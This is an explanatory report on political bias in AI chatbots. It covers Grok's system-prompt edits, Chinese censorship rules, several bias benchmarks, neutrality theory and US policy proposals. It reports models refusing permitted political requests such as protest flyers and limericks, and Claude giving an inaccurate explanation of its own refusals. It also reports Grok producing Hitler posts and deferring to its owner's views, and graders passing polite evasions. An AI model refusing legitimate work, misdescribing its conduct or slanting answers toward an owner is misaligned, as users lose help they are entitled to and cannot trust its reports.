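It is less clear which sentence caused the Hitler posts. xAI later blamed a software update on the night of July 7 that restored some old instructions for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. One included the phrase "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison could not find that line in the prompts xAI had published, so the published record was incomplete. Some users had also been provoking Grok on purpose. But whichever instructions were responsible, a few sentences about tone had far worse results than xAI says it intended.

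The New York Times tested the prompts more systematically, running 41 political questions through Grok under several of the prompts xAI had used, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. One question asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok's answer named neither side. In June, Musk publicly criticized a Grok reply to a user that said right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, and he promised a fix. With the July 6 prompt, Grok's answer to the Times's question was the left.

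By July 11, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half of the questions but left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion (the Times, quoted in FlowingData, 2025). So the prompts changed Grok's politics quickly but not precisely. A version for businesses that ran without these prompts gave more neutral answers.

xAI's next model, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question, although its prompt did not tell it to. The likely explanation is that it identified with its company and searched for the company's position. On July 15, xAI added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis", as Willison reported. A model can therefore end up agreeing with a powerful person without anyone having ordered it.

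The evidence here shows pressure from an owner, not from the government. Musk complained publicly, and his company changed the prompt soon afterward. He had supported Trump's campaign and worked in his administration, but no public evidence shows that an official asked for these edits. The edits show how quickly a lab could act if an official asked.

### Choosing what a model reads before it answers

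Many chatbots search the web before they reply, so a lab can also influence political answers through the sources its model finds. In an October 2026 study by the design studio Convovo, researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and insisted on one name. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, GPT picked the Democrat in 97 percent of its answers and Grok picked the Republican in 92 percent. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39 percent of Grok's answers.

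The researchers then turned off web search for a sample of 30 races. Grok refused to choose in 27 of them and picked the Democrat in the other three. GPT still picked the Democrat in 24. In this small sample, Grok's Republican lean seems to have come from its searches, while GPT's Democratic lean was mostly there without them. A lab trying to correct the two models would have to change different things in each.

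Each request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the researchers had not written and could not see. This text might have been political or purely technical. Even when a company publishes its prompts, outsiders trying to explain a model's political lean may not have all of its instructions.

### What binding rules do to Chinese models

Since 2023 China has required public AI services to follow state rules on political content. Chinese models are therefore the best available evidence of how a legal duty can change what a model says, although China's rules are much harsher than anything a US official has proposed.

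*R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 censored. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company, censored only about 13 percent of them. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the researchers chose prompts that R1 was known to censor. But DeepSeek used V3 to help make R1, so the company probably added much of the censorship in later training. The same national rules can evidently lead to different amounts of censorship, depending on how a company trains each model.

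Such rules can also have fairly narrow effects. In the Post's test, DeepSeek's model leaned left on American political questions, much as OpenAI's did.

American models avoid criticizing some foreign governments too. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from DeepSeek and five American companies. It asked them for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. According to its report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the models refused 14 percent of requests about places that allow such criticism, such as Chile and Japan, and 34 percent about places that punish it, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia.

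The requests came from Australia, where Thai law doesn't apply, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused to make a flyer about the king. The Board had turned off the extra filters on the cloud services it used, so these refusals probably came from the models themselves. Any business that built a product on one of those models could pass the refusals on to its customers.

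The Board could not determine the cause. The models may have learned from text in which criticism of these governments was rare, or their training may have made them cautious about putting protesters in danger. Some labs may have restricted the topics deliberately. The models' own explanations don't help much. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it would not make protest flyers about any world leader, but it made them about Trump and King Charles. The results are consistent with indirect pressure from restrictive laws, but they don't show that any government contacted a lab.

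### Refusing, hedging and listing views

Under the fairness rules, a station played music instead of a controversial program when the program might cost more than it was worth. A lab has a similar choice, and it loses very little by avoiding a political question. A user who can't get an opinion on the minimum wage will probably still come back for help with a spreadsheet.

The simplest way for a model to avoid a question is to refuse to answer it. The model can also hedge so much that nobody could object, or list what each side says without indicating how strong the evidence is. Such a list suits a question about values, but when the question is factual, the list can hide false balance because it looks thorough.

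The Oversight Board's test gives some idea of how common avoidance is. Asked for yes-or-no opinions on governments and leaders, models declined 41 percent of the time, whether or not the place restricted speech. But the Board counted as a refusal any answer that gave both sides without a yes or no, and many people would prefer such an answer to a one-word verdict on whether to support the Japanese government. The rate also varied greatly between models, and Grok, Llama and DeepSeek almost never declined.

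Consumer chatbots are particularly careful about elections. In the Convovo study, the ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to recommend candidates, although the developer versions of the models did. OpenAI said that most people use the app, which is a fair objection to treating the 97 percent figure as typical of ChatGPT. But the lead researcher later got recommendations from the apps with simple prompts. These largely matched the earlier results, so the refusals had hidden the lean without removing it.

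Just before the November election, McQue reported for NPR that chatbots were recommending candidates (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). When pushed, four of the five chatbots NPR tested listed people to vote for, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

A chatbot that declines to choose a candidate can still give voters wrong information. NPR reported on a study of seven chatbots that found that 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9 percent of answers had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. These errors don't favor a party, so a lab that worried only about accusations of bias might give them too little attention.

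Few listeners knew when a station had dropped a program, but users can see when a chatbot refuses to answer, and the refusal can itself bring accusations of censorship. That may be why Meta advertised fewer refusals and OpenAI wrote a rule against avoiding topics. Pressure over bias can therefore make a model answer more political questions or fewer, depending on what critics complain about.

Hedging is harder to catch. Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 check some of the grades in a test of whether models treated both political sides equally. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. If a lab used such a grader in training, its model could learn to dodge political requests politely.

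## How political balance in a model is measured

The White House memo on buying AI requires no particular test of political balance. Labs and researchers use several, which rest on different ideas of what neutral means:

| Test | What the testers do | What counts as neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Political questionnaire | have the model agree or disagree with fixed statements | a place near the middle of the scale |
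| Paired requests | send matching requests from opposing sides | equally good help for both |
| Ratings by people | show answers to supporters of both parties | answers that readers don't see as leaning |
| Scoring against facts | check claims, or swap the political labels on the same evidence | accuracy, and one standard of evidence for both sides |

### Questionnaires

The early tests used quizzes written for people. One of these, the Political Compass, has 62 statements on subjects from globalization to abortion. Brookings used it along with a 16-question quiz from Pew. According to *MillStone* (2025), several teams gave models such quizzes in 2023 and 2024, and all found that the models leaned somewhat left of center.

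Quizzes are easy to run and repeat, but they usually force the model to pick an answer. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* put 62 quiz statements to GPT-4 without forcing it to pick. GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 and answered only five directly. So a forced quiz could find a preference that GPT-4's users would seldom have seen.

David Rozado, who has published several studies of this kind, wrote *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. He conceded that forced choices don't reflect how people normally use chatbots, and he combined quizzes with three other measures. He checked whether a model's wording was closer to that of Republican or Democratic members of Congress, which policies it recommended, and how warmly it described politicians on each side. All four measures showed most chatbots leaning left, by varying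 amounts, which is better evidence than a quiz alone.

The choice of questions also affects the result. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested models on real Swiss referendums. Grok and Mistral voted no about equally often on progressive and conservative proposals, which looks more like caution about change than ideology. A cautious model would look conservative on a quiz full of progressive proposals, and vice versa. Asking in a different language also changed many of Mistral's and Llama's votes, but hardly any of GPT-5.4's.

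### Paired requests and charged questions

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test closer to ordinary use. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. One prompt might ask for help defending the Democrats' healthcare policy, and its partner for help defending the Republicans'. The tasks included essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the answers on three measures:

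- Even-handedness: whether both answers were helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- Opposing perspectives: whether an answer acknowledged the other side's arguments.
- Refusals: whether the model declined to help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Llama 4 also refused most often, 9 percent of the time. The models scored much lower on acknowledging opposing perspectives. Opus 4.1 scored highest, doing so in 46 percent of its answers.

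Anthropic used its own model to judge both Claude and its competitors' models. It also ran Claude with a system prompt it had just updated to ask for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. The company disclosed all this and published the prompts so that others could repeat the test, and Claude did not get the top score. When GPT-5 graded a sample, it agreed with Claude's grades on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent agreement among people doing a similar task.

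This agreement shows that the graders were consistent, but both could still be wrong, because two models trained on much the same text may miss the same things. The graders' scores differed most for Llama 4, where GPT-5 had rated some polite evasions as even-handed.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published a month before Anthropic's test, took a different approach. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. On immigration, one version complained of "racist border militarization" and another said "our country is being invaded". GPT-5 graded each answer for five faults:

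1. dismissing the user's political view;
2. amplifying the user's slant;
3. presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
4. covering one side where several legitimate views exist, unless the user asked for one side; and
5. refusing a political question without a good reason.

The scale runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. At worst, OpenAI's older models scored 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models did about 30 percent better. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, so a score of 0.1 is hard to interpret by itself, though the scores are useful for comparing two models under the same rules.

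Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI left web search out of the test, which is a significant gap because Grok's Republican picks in the 2026 midterm study seemed to come largely from its searches.

Both labs have since replaced the models whose scores they published. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its newer Fable 5 and Mythos 5 performed similarly to earlier Claude models on prompts about bias and integrity.

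### What readers of both parties see

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, relied on readers to judge political slant. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs, which produced 180,126 judgments.

On 18 of the 30 questions, readers thought nearly all the models leaned left. Harrison reports that Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, with about four times the perceived slant of Google's. xAI's models came second, although Elon Musk promotes them as an alternative to "woke" AI. When the researchers told the models to take a neutral stance, readers found the answers less slanted and better, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models.

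With this method, researchers don't have to decide where the political center is, but readers may mistake an unwelcome fact for slant. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall mostly asked about conflicts between values, such as the death penalty, which facts alone can't settle, so that mistake is less likely to explain their results. But Hall accepts that a correct answer may not look neutral. Large surveys are also too expensive to repeat for every new model, and he doesn't think AI can yet predict people's ratings accurately enough to replace the surveys.

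In June 2026 the Washington Post put the same questions to newer models. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, limited each answer to 30 words and recorded whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results:

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
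|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers, and Claude in 57 percent. GPT-5.5 gave an exclusively right-leaning answer once. When the Post asked each question five times, the proportions stayed fairly stable.

OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that people don't normally use Claude this way and that it usually has more room for context. The objection is fair, since 30 words may hold only one argument about taxes. But it doesn't explain why that argument so often came from the left, and Gemini fit in both sides.

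### Testing for a double standard

A model that favors the left on some question may simply be following the evidence. Rozado and the psychologist Philip Tetlock tried to separate these possibilities in a framework that they published in 2026. Rozado and Tetlock's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, a grant proposal for the project, defines two quantities. Viewpoint preference is how much more favorably a model treats one side's people and ideas. Epistemic integrity covers how fairly it tests claims and weighs evidence, how well it can describe each side's views, and how accurate its facts and forecasts are. They combine the two in a formula:

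ideological bias = viewpoint preference × (1 − epistemic integrity)

Suppose a model has a viewpoint preference of 0.6. If its integrity is 0.9, its bias is 0.6 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.06. If its integrity is only 0.5, its bias is 0.3. The idea is that a preference matters less in a model that follows the evidence even when it contradicts that preference.

This approach works better for facts than for values. A model with perfect integrity would have a bias of zero even if it strongly preferred one side. It could know every relevant fact about abortion, describe both positions well, and still urge every user to vote for the same side. Most people on the other side would call that biased, with some justification.

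In a "turnabout test," Rozado and Tetlock give a model two versions of a case that differ only in their politics. They might submit the same mathematical proof or résumé twice, once from a left-leaning person and once from a right-leaning one. Across thirty models, they found a modest average preference for people on the left, which shrank as models became more capable.

The preference was larger when the evidence itself was political, such as a study whose result favored one side's policy. More capable models were no better, and telling the models to ignore political cues helped only partly.

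The proof and résumé tests probably give the clearest evidence of bias of all these methods, because the author's politics can't make a proof more or less valid. The policy tests are harder to interpret, because a careful reader may reasonably doubt a study more when it contradicts many earlier ones. Some of the difference could therefore come from what the models already know about the subject. Rozado and Tetlock have not yet compared the models with people, who might do worse.

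Other testers check facts directly. In May 2026 the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) adds that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mainly leaned right. A month later, the Post found that Grok leaned left.

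A model can also be neutral between parties and unreliable about all of them. *Polistemics* (2026) tested how well models relay parties' positions from supplied evidence. It found little difference in how the models treated the parties. The bigger problem was that models often answered confidently when the evidence was vague or contradictory.

### Five pairs of answers, scored three ways

Suppose a model receives five pairs of requests, and graders apply three rules. A pair passes the equal-treatment rule if both answers are equally helpful and detailed, which is roughly Anthropic's idea. It passes the neutrality rule if the model neither gives its own political opinion nor refuses without a good reason, which covers two of the five faults on OpenAI's list. It passes the accuracy rule if neither answer misleads the user about the evidence.

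| Requests | Answers | Equal treatment | No side taken | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays for and against a higher minimum wage | two good essays of the same length | pass | pass | pass |
| Jokes about a Democratic and a Republican senator | a joke about one, a refusal for the other | fail | fail | pass |
| A supporter and an opponent of photo ID for voters each ask the model's opinion | it agrees with each of them | pass | fail | pass |
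| The case that people are warming the planet, and the case that they aren't | a full case for the first, a two-sentence correction for the second | fail | pass | pass |
| A worried parent and a vaccine campaigner each ask whether vaccines cause autism | both hear that experts are divided | pass | pass | fail |
| Score | | 60% | 60% | 80% |

The model scores 60 percent under both of the first two rules, but for different reasons. The equal-treatment rule penalizes the climate correction but not flattering both sides about photo ID. The rule against taking sides does the reverse.

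The lab could raise its equal-treatment score to 80 percent by having the model write a full, confident case that people aren't warming the planet, but its accuracy score would fall to 60 percent. It could also shorten both climate answers to two sentences, which would protect accuracy but explain too little for users who wanted a proper explanation. If the lab reported only one of these scores, an outsider could not tell whether the model had become fairer.

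### Why the results disagree

Claude scored about 95 percent in Anthropic's test, but a newer version gave only left-leaning arguments 43 percent of the time in the Post's test. The settings also differed, and the tests measured different things. Anthropic mostly checked whether Claude would help each side equally when asked, while the Post asked open questions and recorded what the model volunteered. A model might therefore do well on Anthropic's test and still volunteer mostly one side's arguments in the Post's.

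The choice of topics also affects the score. Anthropic counted every pair equally, so a minor topic mattered as much as immigration, and it acknowledged that an ideal test might give more weight to topics the public cares about. But a list based on public concern would change with the news, so a lab's score could change even if its model did not.

A test's result also depends on where its designers put the political center. The Post cited GPT-5.5's and DeepSeek's opposition to the death penalty, which most Americans have long supported, as evidence of a left lean. The same position would look ordinary in countries that abolished the death penalty decades ago. Public opinion also changes, so a model could end up further from the center while giving the same answers.

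When a model grades political balance, the result depends on where that model places the center. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models sort news articles by political slant. The models often labeled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left content but only 2 percent of far-right content. A lab that relied on such a grader might push its model to the right to correct a slant that wasn't there, and miss far-right answers. These results are for news classification, though, and a grader with detailed instructions may do better.

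Forcing a model to answer can make a small preference look large. Suppose a model rates the candidates in every race almost equally but slightly favors the Democrat. If researchers require a name, it will choose the Democrat every time, as a strongly partisan model would, but if they let it decline, it may never choose. The forced result still matters to a user who insists on a name, but it doesn't measure how strongly the model leans.

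### When one side has better evidence

Paired tests work well for the minimum wage, where both sides have serious arguments, but they can reward false balance when one side is mostly wrong about the facts. The BBC gave false balance in its coverage of climate change, and a model can do the same on any subject, for any number of users.

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier test, in which models from 2024 and early 2025 were asked about basic rights taken from the United Nations declaration. The researchers wanted direct answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8 percent of the time and avoided the question another 16.7 percent. People disagree about what some of these rights require, but a model is not usefully neutral if it treats a ban on slavery as one view among several.

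The Post's scoring has a related problem. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for the United States conquering territory for its resources, saying this could strengthen the economy. The Post's method counted its answer as more balanced for including that argument. The Decoder objected that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicted with scientific consensus or basic rights, so requiring models to include it could mean diluting the facts. Such conflicts may explain part of the left lean on a few questions, but they don't explain GPT-5.5's support for a single-payer health system, because that choice doesn't depend on facts alone.

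Models sometimes avoid false balance without being told to. *When Roles Fail* (2026) describes models that were assigned one side of a political statement but dropped the role when fact-checking contradicted it. In a paired test, this would look like unequal help. Whether it is a fault depends on what the user wanted. Someone asking whether a claim is true needs the correction, while a debate student asking for the best case for a weak position may reasonably expect to get it, perhaps with a note about the evidence.

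OpenAI's rule handles this better than a simple comparison because it requires coverage of several sides only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". But the grader has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, and people with different politics often disagree about that.

### Whether a model can be neutral at all

Fisher and colleagues argue that no test could certify a model as fully neutral, because full neutrality is impossible. Their argument has several parts:

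- A moderate answer is also a political position, so the middle of the spectrum is not a neutral point.
- Declining to answer can help whichever side is already stronger.
- Neutrality itself rests on values that some people reject, such as tolerance.
- Nobody can fully know a developer's intentions or predict the effects of an answer, so nobody can confirm that either was neutral.
- The training text and the raters introduce biases, and even a model that is neutral on average can give a slanted answer to a particular user.

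The first two points are hard to dispute. Hall similarly concedes that neutral answers may favor the status quo. But a model that helps both parties' supporters write speeches is still more neutral than one that helps only Democrats, even if nobody can say what perfect neutrality would be.

Fisher and colleagues quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it. For a single answer, a lab can have the model refuse, give related information without answering directly, present every reasonable view, or label its own bias. For a whole system, it can treat all users alike, match each user's politics, or disclose the system's lean. The eighth is a market with many differently biased models. Some of these approaches conflict. A lab can't both treat all users alike and tailor answers to their politics, so it still has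 to make a choice that some people will dislike.

Researchers can at least measure some approximations. Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* suggests asking people on each side whether an answer represents their own view fairly, then choosing the answer with the highest approval that all sides reach. Imagine three answers about gun control:

| Answer | Gun-rights supporters who call it fair | Gun-control supporters who call it fair |
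|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% |
| B | 70% | 65% |
| C | 55% | 60% |

Answer B wins because at least 65 percent of each side accept it, compared with 40 percent for A and 55 percent for C. This method doesn't require locating the center, or require anyone to agree with the other side. It can still reward false balance if many people on one side won't call an answer fair unless it endorses something untrue.

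### Whether a test could carry legal weight

None of these tests could yet support a general legal duty to be neutral. Rozado and Tetlock point out that President Trump's order requires both truth-seeking and neutrality but doesn't say how to measure them or what to do when they conflict. Hall similarly notes in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration hasn't explained how to define ideological bias without sliding into censorship. An agency that chose a test would also be choosing a definition of neutrality, and a lab could often point to another reputable test it had passed.

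Requiring a passing score would create problems. If a contract had required 95 percent on Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4.1 would have passed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have failed by one point. With 1,350 pairs, chance can move a score that high by about a point in either direction, and Anthropic warns that results may vary even more between runs. A different grader or system prompt could change the score more than chance does. If the questions are public, a lab can train its model to do well on them, but keeping them secret would prevent outsiders from checking whether the test was fair.

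Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* argues that evaluators should be independent of both the labs and the government, since each has an interest in the result. That seems right, but Forum AI has an interest too, because it builds automated graders trained on the judgments of a bipartisan panel of experts. A panel like that would still have to decide what counts as a reasonable view, much as the FCC once did.

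Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think that benchmarks are not yet reliable enough for the government to require labs to publish benchmark results. They think benchmarks are better used to check claims that a company has already chosen to make. Suppose a lab advertises that its chatbot helps supporters of both parties equally. A regulator sends the chatbot 1,000 matched pairs of requests for campaign speeches, and it refuses 40 percent of the Republican requests and 2 percent of the Democratic ones. No plausible change of grader would remove a gap that large, because refusals are fairly easy to recognize and nobody has to decide which party is right. The evidence would be much less convincing if the chatbot had written every speech and the regulator complained that the Democratic ones were more persuasive.

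## Responses open to governments and labs

No test can yet settle whether a model is neutral, so any response to complaints of bias depends on someone's judgment. The options differ in who judges, what the public can see, how people could abuse them, and how well earlier versions worked. Broadcasters, newspapers and Meta all set up their own ways of handling complaints, partly to keep the government from doing so.

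### Codes and councils

The National Association of Broadcasters, the trade group for American stations, adopted its first radio code in 1929 and a television code in 1952. Stations that followed the television code could display a Seal of Good Practice, and the worst penalty for breaking the code was losing the seal.

A private code could evidently keep speech off the air just as a government rule could. Under the private radio code, from 1939, stations were not supposed to sell time for controversial issues, except in election campaigns. They were supposed to give this time away fairly. The rule helped push Father Charles Coughlin, a priest who bought time for antisemitic talks, off the air. But stations also used it to turn away labor unions, and in 1945 the FCC told a station in Columbus, Ohio, that a blanket refusal to sell such time did not serve the public.

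In 1975 the FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, pressed the networks to keep sex and violence out of the early evening. The National Association of Broadcasters then wrote a "family viewing" period into its code. A federal judge ruled in 1976 that Wiley had unlawfully coerced the industry, but an appeals court threw out that ruling in 1979, holding that the FCC should have considered the dispute first.

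An antitrust case ended the code. The Justice Department sued in 1979 over the code's limits on advertising, arguing that they restricted the supply of commercial time and raised its price. In 1982 a judge ruled that one of these limits, a ban on advertising two unrelated products in a spot shorter than a minute, was illegal. The association settled and dropped the whole code early the next year, including programming standards that the government had not challenged.

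A joint code for AI labs might survive an antitrust suit, since a rule about political answers doesn't limit how much anyone can sell. The family viewing dispute is more worrying because it suggests that an official could get the whole industry to accept a rule he had no clear power to impose, which everyone could then call voluntary.

Several foundations started the National News Council in 1973, and it had no connection to the government. Its members, some of them journalists, investigated complaints that national news organizations had been inaccurate or unfair. It could not fine anyone or order a correction, so it depended on news organizations to publicize rulings against themselves. *The New York Times* refused to cooperate, regarding the council as a form of regulation, and many other outlets ignored its findings. It ruled on only about 240 complaints in eleven years and closed in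 1984, short of money and support.

Meta's Oversight Board began taking cases in 2020 and still exists. Unlike the council, it has money that Meta put into a trust and can't take back, and a promise from Meta to obey its rulings on individual posts. Its policy advice isn't binding. In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking program and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticized the company for announcing the changes hastily. A lab could set up a similar board for chatbot answers, but a ruling on one answer would not correct a tendency that shows up only across thousands of them.

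### What the current proposals have in common

| Option | Who judges fairness | What the public sees | How people could abuse it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality duty | an agency | its rulings, if it publishes them | officials punish opponents | the Fairness Doctrine |
| Required disclosure | anyone who reads the documents | prompts, policies, test results | critics quote selectively | voluntary so far, with gaps |
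| Independent evaluation | the evaluator | scores and methods | someone picks a friendly evaluator | many tests that disagree |
| User choice | each user | labels and settings | labs flatter users or mislabel models | partisan models that don't match their labels |
| Competition policy | customers | little that is new | officials trade approvals for concessions | the Paramount merger |
| Limits on officials | judges | what officials asked for | lawsuits deter useful warnings | little, since most are only proposals |

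### A legal duty to be neutral

Senator Josh Hawley's 2019 bill on social media, which did not become law, would have imposed about as strict a neutrality duty as possible. Brookings quotes his office's explanation that large companies would have to prove their neutrality "by clear and convincing evidence". A company that failed would have lost its protection from lawsuits over what users post. Under the Fairness Doctrine, the person complaining had to show that a station had been unreasonable. Hawley's bill would have put the burden of proof on the company instead, and no AI lab could meet its standard with today's tests.

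Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act takes a softer approach. Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026) reports that every provider of a "high-risk" AI system would need a yearly outside audit for discrimination by viewpoint or political affiliation. As written, this requirement protects liberals as much as conservatives, but her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* lists the audits under the heading "Protecting Conservatives". An auditor would therefore know what the sponsor expected to find. The bill was still a discussion draft in April 2026, when her office published praise from a supporter who called it "a major MAGA victory" (*Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*).

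The best argument for a legal duty is that it can be public. A lab could read the rule and challenge a ruling, as GB News did against Ofcom. Informal pressure, such as a phone call from an official, is harder to challenge. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that a standard, even if applied evenly, would forbid developers from building a model around a particular outlook.

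The groups also doubt that officials can be trusted to judge accuracy. A World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that vaccines do not cause autism. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now calls that statement "not an evidence-based claim". If an agency with that view enforced a truth standard, it could penalize a correct chatbot answer. The groups say they would equally oppose a future commission that used the same power over climate science or American history.

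### Publishing prompts, policies and test results

Labs already disclose a good deal voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their behavior policies, and xAI has published system prompts for Grok. M-26-04 lets federal agencies ask their vendors for more, but the public has no such right. A House bill would set transparency, incident-reporting and outside-audit requirements for developers of advanced AI. It is among the bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), and none of them had reached the House floor by mid-September.

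System prompts seem the best place to start with disclosure, since labs have already written them. The three groups cite a 2026 survey by Anna Neumann and colleagues, *Who Controls the Conversation?*, in which 89 percent of participants supported some level of system prompt transparency. "Some level" could include very limited disclosure, and many of those participants would never read a prompt. But one attentive reader can alert everyone else to an instruction like the one for Grok to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk.

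The groups also suggest requiring model cards, which they compare to nutrition labels. Most widely downloaded models already have one, but some cards are more informative than others. A rule requiring labs to disclose plain facts, such as where the training text came from, would be easier to defend in court than one requiring them to assess their own bias. The law here is unsettled, and some courts seem to be reconsidering how much disclosure the government can demand.

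There are practical objections too:

- A prompt may explain little. Post-training shapes much of a model's politics, and research on what system prompts achieve is contradictory. A lab can also publish an incomplete prompt, as xAI apparently did.
- A prompt can show attackers how a model's safeguards work.
- Published rules give campaigners material. When OpenAI removed the words "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper, the edit itself became news. A long behavior policy contains many sentences that sound bad on their own, and an agency could treat any of them as a promise to consumers.

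If every specific rule invites a complaint, a lab has reason to write vague rules and give its raters the details in private, which could make its public documents worse. Publishing old versions of the documents alongside new ones, with a reason for each change, would make it harder for critics to misrepresent an edit, though they could still quote the worst line.

### Outside evaluators

A lab's own test results are easy to dismiss, so outside evaluation is an obvious remedy. Newspapers and universities already test models without any legal mandate, as the Washington Post did in 2026. But these tests define neutrality differently, and a lab that pays for its audit will prefer an auditor whose definition suits it, as will a government that appoints the auditor.

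An outside review can also avoid the main question. The one Facebook ordered in 2018 collected conservatives' complaints without testing them. It would be better for evaluators from opposing sides to agree on the questions and grading rules before seeing any answers, and for everything to be published afterward. They might fail to agree, but the public would then know which questions divided them. However, audits cost money, and an official who can order one has another way to punish a lab.

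### More choice and more companies

A lab could let users choose how a model handles politics, for example with settings for a neutral summary, a debate between two sides or a declared point of view. This needs no new law, and users can already choose among chatbots, while businesses can write their own system prompts. Officials would also find it harder to complain about a model's answer if it varied with the settings users had chosen.

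Political labels on models are unreliable, though, as Gab's supposedly conservative model Arya showed. Many users would never change the default, so people would keep fighting over what it should be. And a model that learns each user's politics might tell people they are right even when they are wrong about the facts.

Competition policy would try to give users more companies to choose from. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation want the FTC to address concentration in the AI industry through competition enforcement instead of policing AI answers. Other regulation can reduce users' choice. R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) counts more than 1,800 pending AI bills, most of them in the states, and warns that conflicting state rules discourage smaller firms. Federal audits and disclosure duties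 could also discourage them.

More companies would not guarantee more variety, since readers in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's survey saw a similar lean in nearly every company's models. Antitrust cases take years. They also give officials leverage over companies, as the FCC's review of the Paramount merger did.

### Limits on what officials can do

The remaining proposals restrict the government instead of the labs. On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework with more than two dozen recommendations for Congress. It asked Congress to stop the government from coercing AI providers and other technology companies into banning, requiring or changing content because of "partisan or ideological agendas" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). It also asked Congress to give Americans a way to seek redress from agencies that try to censor expression on AI platforms or dictate what information those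 platforms provide.

Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026) welcomed the idea but found it ironic given the administration's treatment of Anthropic. The FTC's proposal on ideological objectives, released three months later, is also hard to reconcile with the framework.

The right of redress does not exist yet. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) notes that the White House framework gives no details on how to turn its ideas into law. EDUCAUSE's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) says there is no guarantee that Congress will act on it soon.

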